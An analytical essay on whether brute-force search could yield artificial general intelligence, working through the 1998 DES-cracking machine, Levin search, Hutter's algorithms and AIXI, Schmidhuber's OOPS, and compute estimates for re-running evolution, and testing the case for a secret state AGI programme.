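# Brute-force routes to artificial general intelligence: very large hardware, state programmes and secrecy

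## What brute force means, and the argument to be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, from writing software and planning experiments to learning an unfamiliar job. Most proposals for building it assume that somebody must first learn a good deal about how intelligence works. The brute-force proposal is that anyone with enough computers could skip that step by generating enormous numbers of candidate programs, testing them all and keeping the ones that perform well. Natural selection produced human brains in much the same way, without anyone understanding how they worked. If the proposal is right, AGI would depend mainly on money and hardware, and a rich state or its military could build it early, perhaps in secret.

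Computer scientists call this method search. A procedure generates candidate solutions, scores each one on a test and keeps those that score well. The test is called the evaluator or, in work modelled on biological evolution, the fitness function. A search uses compute, which is the amount of calculation available or used. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions a Japanese supercomputer that runs at 10^17 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 17 zeros), or about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a day. The same essay gives an estimate for the human brain of between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a wide range that reflects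 how little is known about the true figure.

Brute force is search that relies more on trying many candidates than on knowing where to look. A search that tries N candidates and spends c operations making and testing each one takes N × c operations. Knowledge of the problem lowers N because the searcher can skip candidates that cannot be the answer. The difference between brute force and informed search is one of degree.

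An engineer who wants a pendulum that swings there and back in two seconds can calculate its length from a formula in mechanics, L = gT²/4π², where g is gravity and T is the period. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared and T at 2 seconds, the length is 99 centimetres, so the engineer cuts one string and N is 1. Somebody who didn't know mechanics could find the same length by timing a great many strings with a stopwatch.

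Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is further along the scale. According to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), it examined 200 million chess positions a second, against about two for a human player. That makes 36 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the time a tournament allows for a move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, each with about 35 replies, so a plain search of 36 billion positions reaches not quite seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. IBM's programmers therefore added a rule for skipping lines of play that could not change the choice of move, which at best doubles the depth for the same number of positions. Because the search hardly ever reached the end of a game, they also needed an evaluator to judge unfinished positions by features such as material, pawn formation and the safety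 of the king. People usually describe Deep Blue as brute force, which it was compared with Kasparov, but it also relied on a good deal of chess knowledge.

The codebreaker who tries every key of a cipher in turn is at the far end. Researchers disagree about where today's large neural networks fall between the two ends.

### Trying every key

The cipher case is the only one where all the numbers are known. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its unclassified data, and companies in many countries took it up. A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 7.2 × 10^16. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a sound cipher to a well-made combination lock, where a burglar who cannot hear or feel the inner workings has to try one combination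 after another.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to do the dialling. As EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) explains, an ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips, which between them carried some 37,000 search circuits. Each circuit tried 2.5 million keys a second. The evaluator worked in two stages: the chips threw out nearly all the wrong keys, and software on the personal computer checked the few that survived. At a round 90 billion keys a second for the whole machine,

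7.2 × 10^16 keys ÷ (9 × 10^10 keys per second) ≈ 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

for the complete list. The right key may sit anywhere in the list, so the average search takes half as long, a little over four and a half days. In its first public contest, in July 1998, the machine had some luck and found the key after 56 hours, with 24.8% of the list covered.

The project's budget was about $210,000, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the control software. The core team had fewer than ten members, none full-time. A year earlier, the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had told a congressional committee that the government lacked the brute-force capability to break into encrypted information.

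Cryptographers had long doubted this. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls two decades of designs on paper, beginning with the rough estimate he made when the proposed standard was published in 1975. The table compares some of them with the machine EFF built.

| Design | Year | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie, first estimate | 1975 | $650 million | a week |
| Diffie and Martin Hellman | 1977 | $20 million | a day |
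| Michael Wiener | 1993 | under $1 million | 3 hours |
| Blaze and colleagues, large business or government | 1996 | $10 million | 6 minutes |
| Blaze and colleagues, intelligence agency | 1996 | $300 million | 12 seconds |
| EFF, as built | 1998 | under $250,000 | 4.5 days on average |

Blaze and colleagues thought $300 million was a large sum, but not an unusual one for an intelligence service. They noted that it was less than the cost of the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to salvage a single Russian submarine.

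EFF's machine allows a rough check on the paper designs. Speed rises roughly in line with spending on such hardware, so $300 million at EFF's materials cost would have bought about 2,300 copies of the machine and cut the average search to just under three minutes. That is about fourteen times as long as the twelve seconds Blaze and colleagues had calculated, though an agency ordering millions of chips would get better value than a small team ordering one batch. The difference would hardly matter to a codebreaking agency. In a reply to the NSA's criticisms, Blaze and Diffie cited the agency's own estimate that even a single Cray T3D, a general-purpose supercomputer poorly suited to the job, could search all the 56-bit keys in less than 453 days.

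A state could therefore have built a DES-breaking machine well before 1998 and paid for it out of an ordinary intelligence budget. EFF's machine is not evidence that any state did, but EFF described it as the first "unclassified" hardware of its kind, which leaves the possibility open. Hiding such a machine would not have been difficult. Wiener had remarked in 1993 that a director at his employer, a telephone company's research laboratory, could have hidden the cost of his design in a departmental budget. Volunteers on the internet had already broken DES messages by pooling their computers, but a spy agency could never have used that method because, as Diffie points out, real codebreaking needs hardware that its owner can shield from view.

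The same arithmetic shows how abruptly brute force can fail, because every extra binary digit in a key doubles N. Blaze and colleagues recommended 90-bit keys for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. There are 2^34, or about 17 billion, times as many 90-bit keys as 56-bit keys, and EFF's machine would have needed some 440 million years to try them all. Even with a thousand times the budget, the search would have taken about 440,000 years.

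DES was a more favourable case for brute force than AGI is. The codebreakers knew exactly how many keys there were and that one of them was correct, whereas nobody knows how long a list of candidate minds would have to be or whether it would contain a general intelligence. They could also test each key very quickly, because a wrong key turns a message into gibberish, which a chip can detect in well under a millionth of a second. Suppose instead that each candidate is a program that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of the range for the brain, and that it takes a day of observation to tell whether the program is generally intelligent. The Japanese supercomputer could then test one hundred candidates a day. A good evaluator would reject most of the failures much sooner, but designing one requires some idea of the early signs of intelligence, and brute force was supposed to make that kind of insight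 unnecessary.

### Trading hardware for software

The claim that computing power can stand in for understanding is plausible partly because, within limits, programmers see it happen all the time. *How AI timelines are estimated* (Grace, 2015) illustrates this with a graph that has the amount of hardware on one axis and the quality of the software on the other. A curve on the graph joins all the combinations that perform equally well, so moving along it trades some of one for more of the other. Economists draw the same kind of curve, called an indifference curve, through the mixtures of two goods that a shopper would be equally happy with.

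Grace gives an example from the board game Go. The strong program MoGo could reach a given level of play with enough hardware for 64 simulations, while the weak program FatMan needed enough for 1,024. The sixteenfold ratio probably overstates the difference in hardware, because each of FatMan's simulations likely took less computation. Brute force lies at the end of the curve where hardware is plentiful and software is poor.

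How much extra hardware a builder needs at that end depends on the shape of the curve. If a large gain in software sophistication saves only a little hardware, a team with crude methods needs only slightly more hardware than a team with excellent ones. If software counts for much more than hardware, the crude team needs far more hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and had seen suitable data only for chess and Go.

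Chess has since supplied better measurements, which people have read in two ways. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, calculated that the slowest computer on which Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, could play at Kasparov's level was a 1994 desktop with a 100 MHz processor. Deep Blue, in 1997, had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Across the whole comparison, better algorithms reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of between 100 and 1,000. This is encouraging for brute force, because a rich developer with old software could have kept up with the modern program by spending up to a thousand times as much on hardware, and a state might consider such an increase.

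The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose comments Astral Codex Ten reproduces, also concluded from Hippke's data that modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the actual winner used. But he added that better hardware alone could not bring the old algorithms to the standard of 2015, because they "basically" cannot scale that far. A high level of performance may be out of reach on any hardware if the software is poor enough. This second point is the relevant one for the brute-force argument, which is about reaching a level that the crude method has never reached.

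Some critics think the whole picture is misleading. Alexander's essay illustrates their complaint with a Victorian who wants to forecast space travel, notes that the Moon travels through space, and extends the trend in the length of ships until they are as big as the Moon. The trend is real, but getting to space requires the idea of a rocket. The essay also gives a reply from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra: someone with no idea how to build a mind could still re-run evolution until something clever came out, so insight only reduces the compute needed for something already possible. That seems right, but one could also play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and Alexander adds that this would take vastly more compute than exists in the world. "Possible in principle" is therefore a very weak claim, and no conclusion about what a government could do follows from it without an estimate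 of the compute required.

### Copying a brain, and AI that improves itself

Two other routes to AGI often come up alongside brute force. One is to copy a human brain. A later postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes how a detailed three-dimensional map of a particular brain might allow a computer to emulate it. Like brute force, this requires no theory of thought, but the builders do need the map, and they need to know which features of a nerve cell matter. They also have only one design to try, which already works in nature, and a larger computer does not supply the map.

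The other is AI that improves itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that automate AI research and build better systems, which then do the same. On this account, the gains could come from software alone, on existing hardware. The loop needs an AI that is already good at research, whereas brute force is a proposal for building a first capable system without one.

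The two could still occur together. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Grace's summary of part of a book by Bostrom, more hardware means that builders need less understanding and are more likely to use brute force. It also means a larger hardware overhang, a stock of existing machines that could run powerful AI as soon as somebody finds the right software. A state that had built an enormous computer for its search would already have such a stock when the search succeeded, and could use all of it to run copies of the software it had found.

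### The argument

The case for expecting AGI from a hidden state programme has four premises.

1. Search can replace insight: given enough compute, a search will find a general intelligence that its builders do not understand.
2. The compute needed is within a state's reach.
3. A state would build such a programme.
4. It could do so unseen.

Conclusion: general capability might arrive before the public or rival states know of it.

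The conclusion is qualified by "might", but it depends on all four premises, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. For DES, all four look plausible. Search was certain to work, the price was small, an intelligence agency had an obvious use for the result, and the machine would have fitted in a room. For AGI, each premise needs its own evidence. The third, for instance, requires more than a motive. Bostrom mentions a "strong military motive" to develop AI, but only after a list of commercial ones, and a general who wants AGI may still prefer to buy it from a company rather than pay for a search that could find nothing.

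The premises are also in tension with one another. The less insight the builders have, the more compute they must buy, so a generous reading of the first premise makes the second less plausible. A larger computer is harder to hide, which makes the fourth less plausible. If the search turns out to be cheap, private companies could afford it too and might well get there first, in the open. The argument therefore works only if the cost is too high for anyone but a state, yet low enough for that state to pay without the spending revealing the programme.

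## Searching through all possible programs

A computer stores every program as a string of ones and zeros, so it is easy to list all possible programs in order of length: two strings of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits, and so on. If a computer can be generally intelligent, a program that makes it so is somewhere in the list. Someone who tested every string would eventually find it without any theory of intelligence, much as EFF's machine found the right DES key.

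Unlike the list of DES keys, the list of possible programs is infinite. Many programs also run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. A search that waits for each program to finish before starting the next will therefore get stuck.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin found a way round both difficulties in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a two-page Soviet paper from 1973. He recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought the algorithm was too abstract and straightforward to publish, and supported the paper only on condition that Levin include some other results.

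Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the idea behind Levin search with two programs. Someone who doesn't know which will solve a problem faster can run both side by side, each at half speed, and get the answer in at most twice the time the faster one would have taken alone. Levin search does the same with every possible program. Equal shares are impossible because there are infinitely many programs, so a program of length l bits gets a share of 2^-l of the computer's time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The shares never add up to more than the whole, provided that no program in the language is the beginning of a longer one, a condition the language's designers can ensure.

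A real computer has to take the programs in rounds. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, give a procedure that amounts to this:

1. In round k, take every program of at most k bits.
2. Run each program of l bits for at most 2^(k−l) steps.
3. Check its output, and stop if the output solves the problem.
4. If no program succeeds, start round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

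Suppose a 10-bit program would solve the problem in 1,024 steps, including the check. It gets that many steps in round 20, since 2^(20−10) = 1,024. Round 20 takes at most 2^20 steps, or about 1.05 million, and all the earlier rounds together take fewer than that. The whole search therefore needs under 2.1 million steps, about 2,000 times as many as the right program needs alone. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the general proof that the overhead is at most 2^(l+1) for a program of l bits, or 2^l if the programs really do run in parallel.

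The overhead depends on the length of the successful program, not on the size of the problem. If there is an undiscovered fast method of factoring numbers, Levin search already uses it, and the slowdown factor is the same for a ten-digit number as for a ten-thousand-digit one. For this reason theorists call the search optimal. Each extra bit of length delays the search as much as doubling the program's running time would, so the search may stop at a short, slow program before it reaches a long, fast one.

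The search depends on a quick way to check outputs. Most programs produce nothing useful (some, as Hutter notes, just print "Hello World"), so the search must check every output, and its overhead multiplies the checking time too. Levin's theorem covers only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Factoring is one, because a single multiplication shows whether two numbers are the right factors, but nobody has a comparable check for general intelligence.

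### What a state's budget would cover

Suppose a crash programme, a state-led project with money and staff on a wartime scale, could gather enough hardware for 2 × 10^29 steps. There are 2^97 possible 97-bit programs, or about 1.6 × 10^29, so the project could run each of them for one step. Ninety-seven bits is roughly 12 bytes, just enough to store the text "Hello, World".

A program can do little in one step, so the table shows how the maximum length falls as each candidate gets more time. The calculation uses the earlier mid-range figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and counts one FLOP as one step.

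| Time for each program and its test | Longest programs covered | With 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 97 bits | 107 bits |
| A million steps | 77 bits | 87 bits |
| One second at brain speed | 47 bits | 57 bits |
| One day at brain speed | 31 bits | 41 bits |
| Thirty years at brain speed | 17 bits | 27 bits |

A thousandfold increase in the budget adds only about ten bits in every row, because 2^10 is 1,024.

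Nobody knows how long the shortest generally intelligent program would be. It might be quite short if it acquired most of its abilities by learning, as people do. But learning takes computing time, and if the program had to learn for thirty years at the speed of a brain, the search could find it only if it were no more than 17 bits long, about two typed characters. One page of ordinary program text, at 3,000 characters, is 24,000 bits, so there are 2^24,000 possible programs of that length, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

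Better hardware would do little to change this. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber considered a computer with the mass of the Sun, running as fast as physics is thought to allow. In one minute it might find a 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps to run, but it would not find a 300-bit program of the same kind for centuries.

### Hutter's algorithm

In Levin search the factor of 2^l multiplies the entire running time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, showed how to replace it with a factor of 5. His algorithm works on any problem that the user can specify in formal logic, even if checking an answer would be slow. It divides the computer's time among three processes:

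- A tenth of the time goes on writing out every possible mathematical proof. The computer keeps any proof that some program always meets the specification and finishes within a stated time limit.
- A tenth goes on calculating those time limits for the case in hand, to find out which of the proven programs will be fastest.
- The other 80% goes on running the fastest program found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

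Proof takes the place of the evaluator, as the computer only runs programs that are certain to give the right answer. For a problem x and any program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven limit on p's running time. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on x, so on large enough problems the first term usually dominates. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about 2n³ operations, and the best method he cites grows as n^2.81. If an undiscovered method grows only as n² log n, and has a suitable proof, his algorithm already takes no more than five times as long, plus a constant.

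That constant, c, is the number of steps needed to find the proof, about 40 × 2^(m+1) × m² for a proof m bits long. A proof of 125 characters has 1,000 bits, which makes c more than 10^300. The computer would have to do this search only once, because it can save its place in the list of proofs, but no computer could finish that many steps. Hutter called his estimates of the constants "tremendous".

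Chedid proposed a variant that appears to avoid the huge constant and to multiply the running time by only about m². His derivation assumes that the search ends within the time limit of the program it finds. But the search must write out the proof before it can end, and if proofs share the time as programs do in Levin search, that takes at least 2^m steps, which his formula leaves out.

A more basic difficulty for AGI is that Hutter's theorem, as he says, does not help with poorly specified problems, and nobody has specified general intelligence in formal logic.

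### AIXI and AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) also proposes a specification. He observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving, because driving is hard even to define as a problem. In his specification, an agent repeatedly acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

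AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, starts without the knowledge of its surroundings that it would need to calculate the best action. It considers every environment that a program could simulate and rules out those that conflict with its observations so far. It gives each remaining environment a weight of 2^-l, where l is the length of its program in bits, and takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. Suppose a light has flashed on every other turn for a hundred turns. A program for "the light keeps alternating" is shorter than one for "the light alternates until turn 100 and then stays off", which has to store the number 100. If that takes seven extra bits, AIXI gives the second possibility 1/128 of the weight of the first.

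No computer can run AIXI. A procedure can produce successive answers that eventually settle on AIXI's choice, but nobody can ever be sure that they have settled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence. This measure, which is also uncomputable, averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones.

Even in theory, AIXI still requires somebody with enough insight to choose sensible weights. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a bad choice known as the dogmatic prior. An agent with these weights is nearly certain that it will get zero reward for ever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. It may therefore never try anything else or find out that it was wrong.

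AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, because it considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps for each action. The computer first goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate the expected reward of their behaviour. Before each action, it runs all of these programs. Each proposes an action and estimates the reward, and the computer takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within these limits that has such a proof, if intelligence is measured by these estimates.

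AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps for every action, on top of the search for proofs. Levin search incurs its overhead only until it finds a solution, whereas AIXItl incurs it again each time it acts. With l at 97 bits and t at a single step, the crash programme's whole budget would cover one action, even if the search for proofs took no computation. Hutter compared the method to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare, and expected a direct implementation to manage toy environments at best.

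He nevertheless regarded it as progress to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". That description is fair, because the theorems establish that if a suitable program exists, and somebody can supply the check, proof or reward the method needs, then a search procedure for finding it also exists. But they don't show that any physical machine could complete the search. Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) calls Levin's and Hutter's searches "academic exercises" because their guarantees ignore such enormous constants.

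### Making the search practical

Schmidhuber thought the basic idea could still be useful. The overhead of 2^l depends on the program's length in a particular language, so the search is faster in a language where useful programs are short. A computer that has already solved some problems can also build new programs out of the old solutions. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), first described in 2002, uses both ideas. It stores each successful program permanently, so later programs can call, copy or edit it. It spends half of its search time extending the latest successful program and the other half trying new programs.

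Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a very short program can generate the moves for any n. On an ordinary personal computer, OOPS could not get beyond three disks within a week.

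He then had it start with an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. OOPS found a general solution in about a third of a day. It then returned to the puzzle and, within about three more days, found a ten-instruction program that solved it for any number of disks. The program's first three instructions made the search more likely to try the instructions that had worked on the easier task. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search about a thousand times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken several years. In four days OOPS tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs. AI planning programs of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail beyond 15 disks.

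This was an achievement for a general search method, but it relied on a good deal of human knowledge. Schmidhuber supplied an instruction for moving a disk and two for swapping the roles of the pegs, and he made these more likely to come up. He also chose the easier task. OOPS cannot invent a series of easier tasks for itself, and he warned that working through a badly chosen series could take longer than tackling the final task directly. He calculated that OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any preparation if he had used hindsight to cut the language from 73 instructions to the seven that mattered.

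Schaul and Schmidhuber estimated that even a 50-bit program means a slowdown by a factor of about 10^15. They concluded that a designer must choose between a general language with a large slowdown and a specialised one with a small slowdown. In their own test, on logic puzzles with 250 true-or-false variables, the only programs searched were two puzzle-solvers that other researchers had written, one of them run from many random starting points. The search worked well, and was never more than three times slower than the better solver, because people had already done nearly all the searching.

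More recent work quantifies how much such help can speed up a search. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about the structure of a solution at best halves the work. The result applies to searches that learn about a candidate only from its score, which include Levin search and evolutionary methods. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, reach a similar conclusion about learning from data, which is how language models that propose programs get their hints. They conclude that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the data share with the solution. They add that a model with unlimited compute and a way to check its answers could solve task after task by brute force without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

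By this measure, the thousandfold speed-up that OOPS got from its easier task was worth about ten bits. A state with a thousand times as much hardware as its rival would have the same advantage. In the best case, the rival could cancel that advantage with ten bits of the right knowledge, slightly more than it takes to store one typed character.

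## Re-running evolution on computers

Evolution produced human intelligence after testing only a small fraction of possible designs. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate from Eric Baum's *What is Thought?* that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. With 10^40 trials, a blind search through all programs would get no further than those about 132 bits long, or 16 typed characters. Evolution got further because most creatures are slightly altered copies of parents that lived long enough to breed, so nearly every trial begins with a design that already works.

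Programmers can copy natural selection with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidate programs, discards the worst, makes altered copies of the best and repeats the process with the new population. The search can ignore nearly all possible programs if better designs are a small change away from good ones, but if good designs are isolated, it does hardly better than testing every possible program in turn.

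### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that evolution's success should make people confident of building intelligent machines. Moravec compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more formally in 2010:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
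2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Conclusion: people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the first premise. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second could be true for quite different reasons. One possible reason is that engineers are cleverer than natural selection, so a problem that evolution solved cannot be extremely difficult for them. This version needs an independent reason for confidence in engineers, and anyone with enough of that confidence would not need the appeal to evolution. It also leaves open how the engineers would solve the problem.

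The brute-force version of the argument is that engineers could repeat what evolution did. This requires two further conditions: evolving human intelligence must not have taken extraordinary luck, and computers must become fast enough to run the same amount of selection in a reasonable time. The analogy with birds doesn't support the second condition, because the existence of birds showed that flight was possible but not what resources building an aeroplane would take.

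### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the compute needed to re-run evolution by counting neurons. Most evolutionary algorithms use more compute to evaluate candidates than for anything else, and evaluating a candidate mind would plausibly require letting it develop, learn and act. Their estimate leaves out the billions of years before nervous systems appeared, because engineers have electricity and need not reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

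About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, but many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^5 neurons per insect, a deliberately generous figure based on the fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures, which gave 10^25. Humans add almost nothing to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 altogether.

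Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and Shulman and Bostrom rounded up to a billion. To fit that into one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron takes c FLOP/s, the speed required is

10^25 neurons × c FLOP/s × 10^9 = c × 10^34 FLOP/s

c depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knows. The table applies the formula to the neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom mention, and also gives the total operations in a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds).

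| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model of a neuron in many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

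Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end is consistent with their inputs, but the lower end looks a thousand times too low. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating a neuron with one operation every thousand seconds, and nothing in the paper suggests that this is possible.

The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with real hardware. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, computers would become about 10^15 times as powerful in a century, just enough to reach 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take another twenty years, and reaching 10^44 would take nearly two centuries in all. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of progress would not provide enough computing power, and the corrected figure strengthens their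 conclusion.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The one-year deadline determines how fast the computer must be but does not affect the total number of operations, so the total is the right figure to compare with the best-known later estimate. That estimate comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, on when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several biological quantities as rough guides to the compute required. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the amount of calculation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

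Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the derivation. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. There are perhaps 10^21 nematodes at any time, and each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, so

10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans did not exist for most of the period.

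The abstract neuron model in the table gives 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so the two estimates are close, though partly by luck. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra allowed about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's insects would bring the total to about 10^43 FLOP.

The researcher Ege Erdil instead based an estimate on the Earth's energy supply, in a calculation that Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules of solar energy a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at a temperature of 3 kelvin the Earth's supply would cover about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil divided this by about 10^11 because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin, one arithmetic operation probably needs hundreds of erasures, real systems use far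 more energy than the physical minimum, and most of the energy never went into evolution. The result is 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt thought the physical minimum was too generous a standard. They used the energy that a human brain or a human body spends on its computation, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both close to Cotra's figure.

All of these numbers are far beyond what a state could buy. The crash programme with 2 × 10^29 FLOP would fall short of 10^41 by a factor of 5 × 10^11. If the largest possible run grew fourfold every year, it would reach 10^41 FLOP after about 19 years, because 4^19.4 is about 5 × 10^11.

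Such growth would exceed the energy supply long before then. Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules, which is all the solar energy the Earth absorbs in 25,000 years. Even with all of that solar energy available, finishing the run in one year would require chips 25,000 times as efficient. A government that wanted to re-run evolution would therefore have to find a method that uses far less energy.

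### What engineers could leave out

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and from an engineer's point of view most of it was wasted. Much of the selection was driven by contests between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring. A bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, so in many environments the cleverer animal leaves fewer offspring, and where most animals die young, there is little time for learning to be useful. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this, for instance by giving candidates intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

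They did not know whether it would save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of compute, where each order is a factor of ten. The crash programme would need a saving of about 12 orders if abstract neurons are good enough, and about 22 if the detailed model is necessary. A saving of 25 orders is conceivable only for the more compute-intensive versions, because it would reduce Cotra's 10^41 operations to 10^16, and the K computer would then evolve a human-level mind in one second.

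The time a mind needs to learn sets a limit in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten reports another of Cotra's anchors, the computation in one human childhood, as 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The crash programme would have enough computation for 200,000 such childhoods, or 200 generations of 1,000 candidates. Human ancestors have gone through about 240,000 generations since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees, assuming 25 years per generation, and they started with an already very capable brain. Engineers could do better by testing small brains first and rejecting poor candidates early, if they knew how to recognise a promising young mind.

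### The cost of a world

Cotra's total covers only the neurons. Sempere objects that a brain has to respond to something, so a computer that re-runs evolution must simulate the surroundings as well. Simulating a board for a program that learns Go takes almost no computation, but an animal's surroundings include food, predators, weather and other animals.

Sempere gives the video game Minecraft as an example of a simulated world that needs little computation, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that the hardware for one copy would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in a billion years. A supercomputer simulating the Earth's atmosphere would perform about 4 × 10^29 in the same time. Both totals are negligible compared with 10^41.

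This makes the objection look weaker than it is, because a single copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. One copy uses as much compute as the brains of 50 million of Cotra's worms. If 50 million animals could share a copy, the world would need as much compute as their brains, and the total would only double. If every animal needed its own copy, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and proposes simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, that would take 10^60 FLOP even at one operation per atom per second, a rate they consider far too low.

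Shulman and Bostrom doubted that such realism would be necessary, or even helpful. An artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature, which also rewards quick reflexes and sharp eyesight. They also considered letting robots evolve in the real world, where physics would not have to be simulated, but the robots would have to live at natural speed and important steps might take millions of years. Cotra, too, expected that simulating the brains would probably take more computation than simulating the environment, though a commenter on Sempere's essay found this hard to justify for the evolution anchor.

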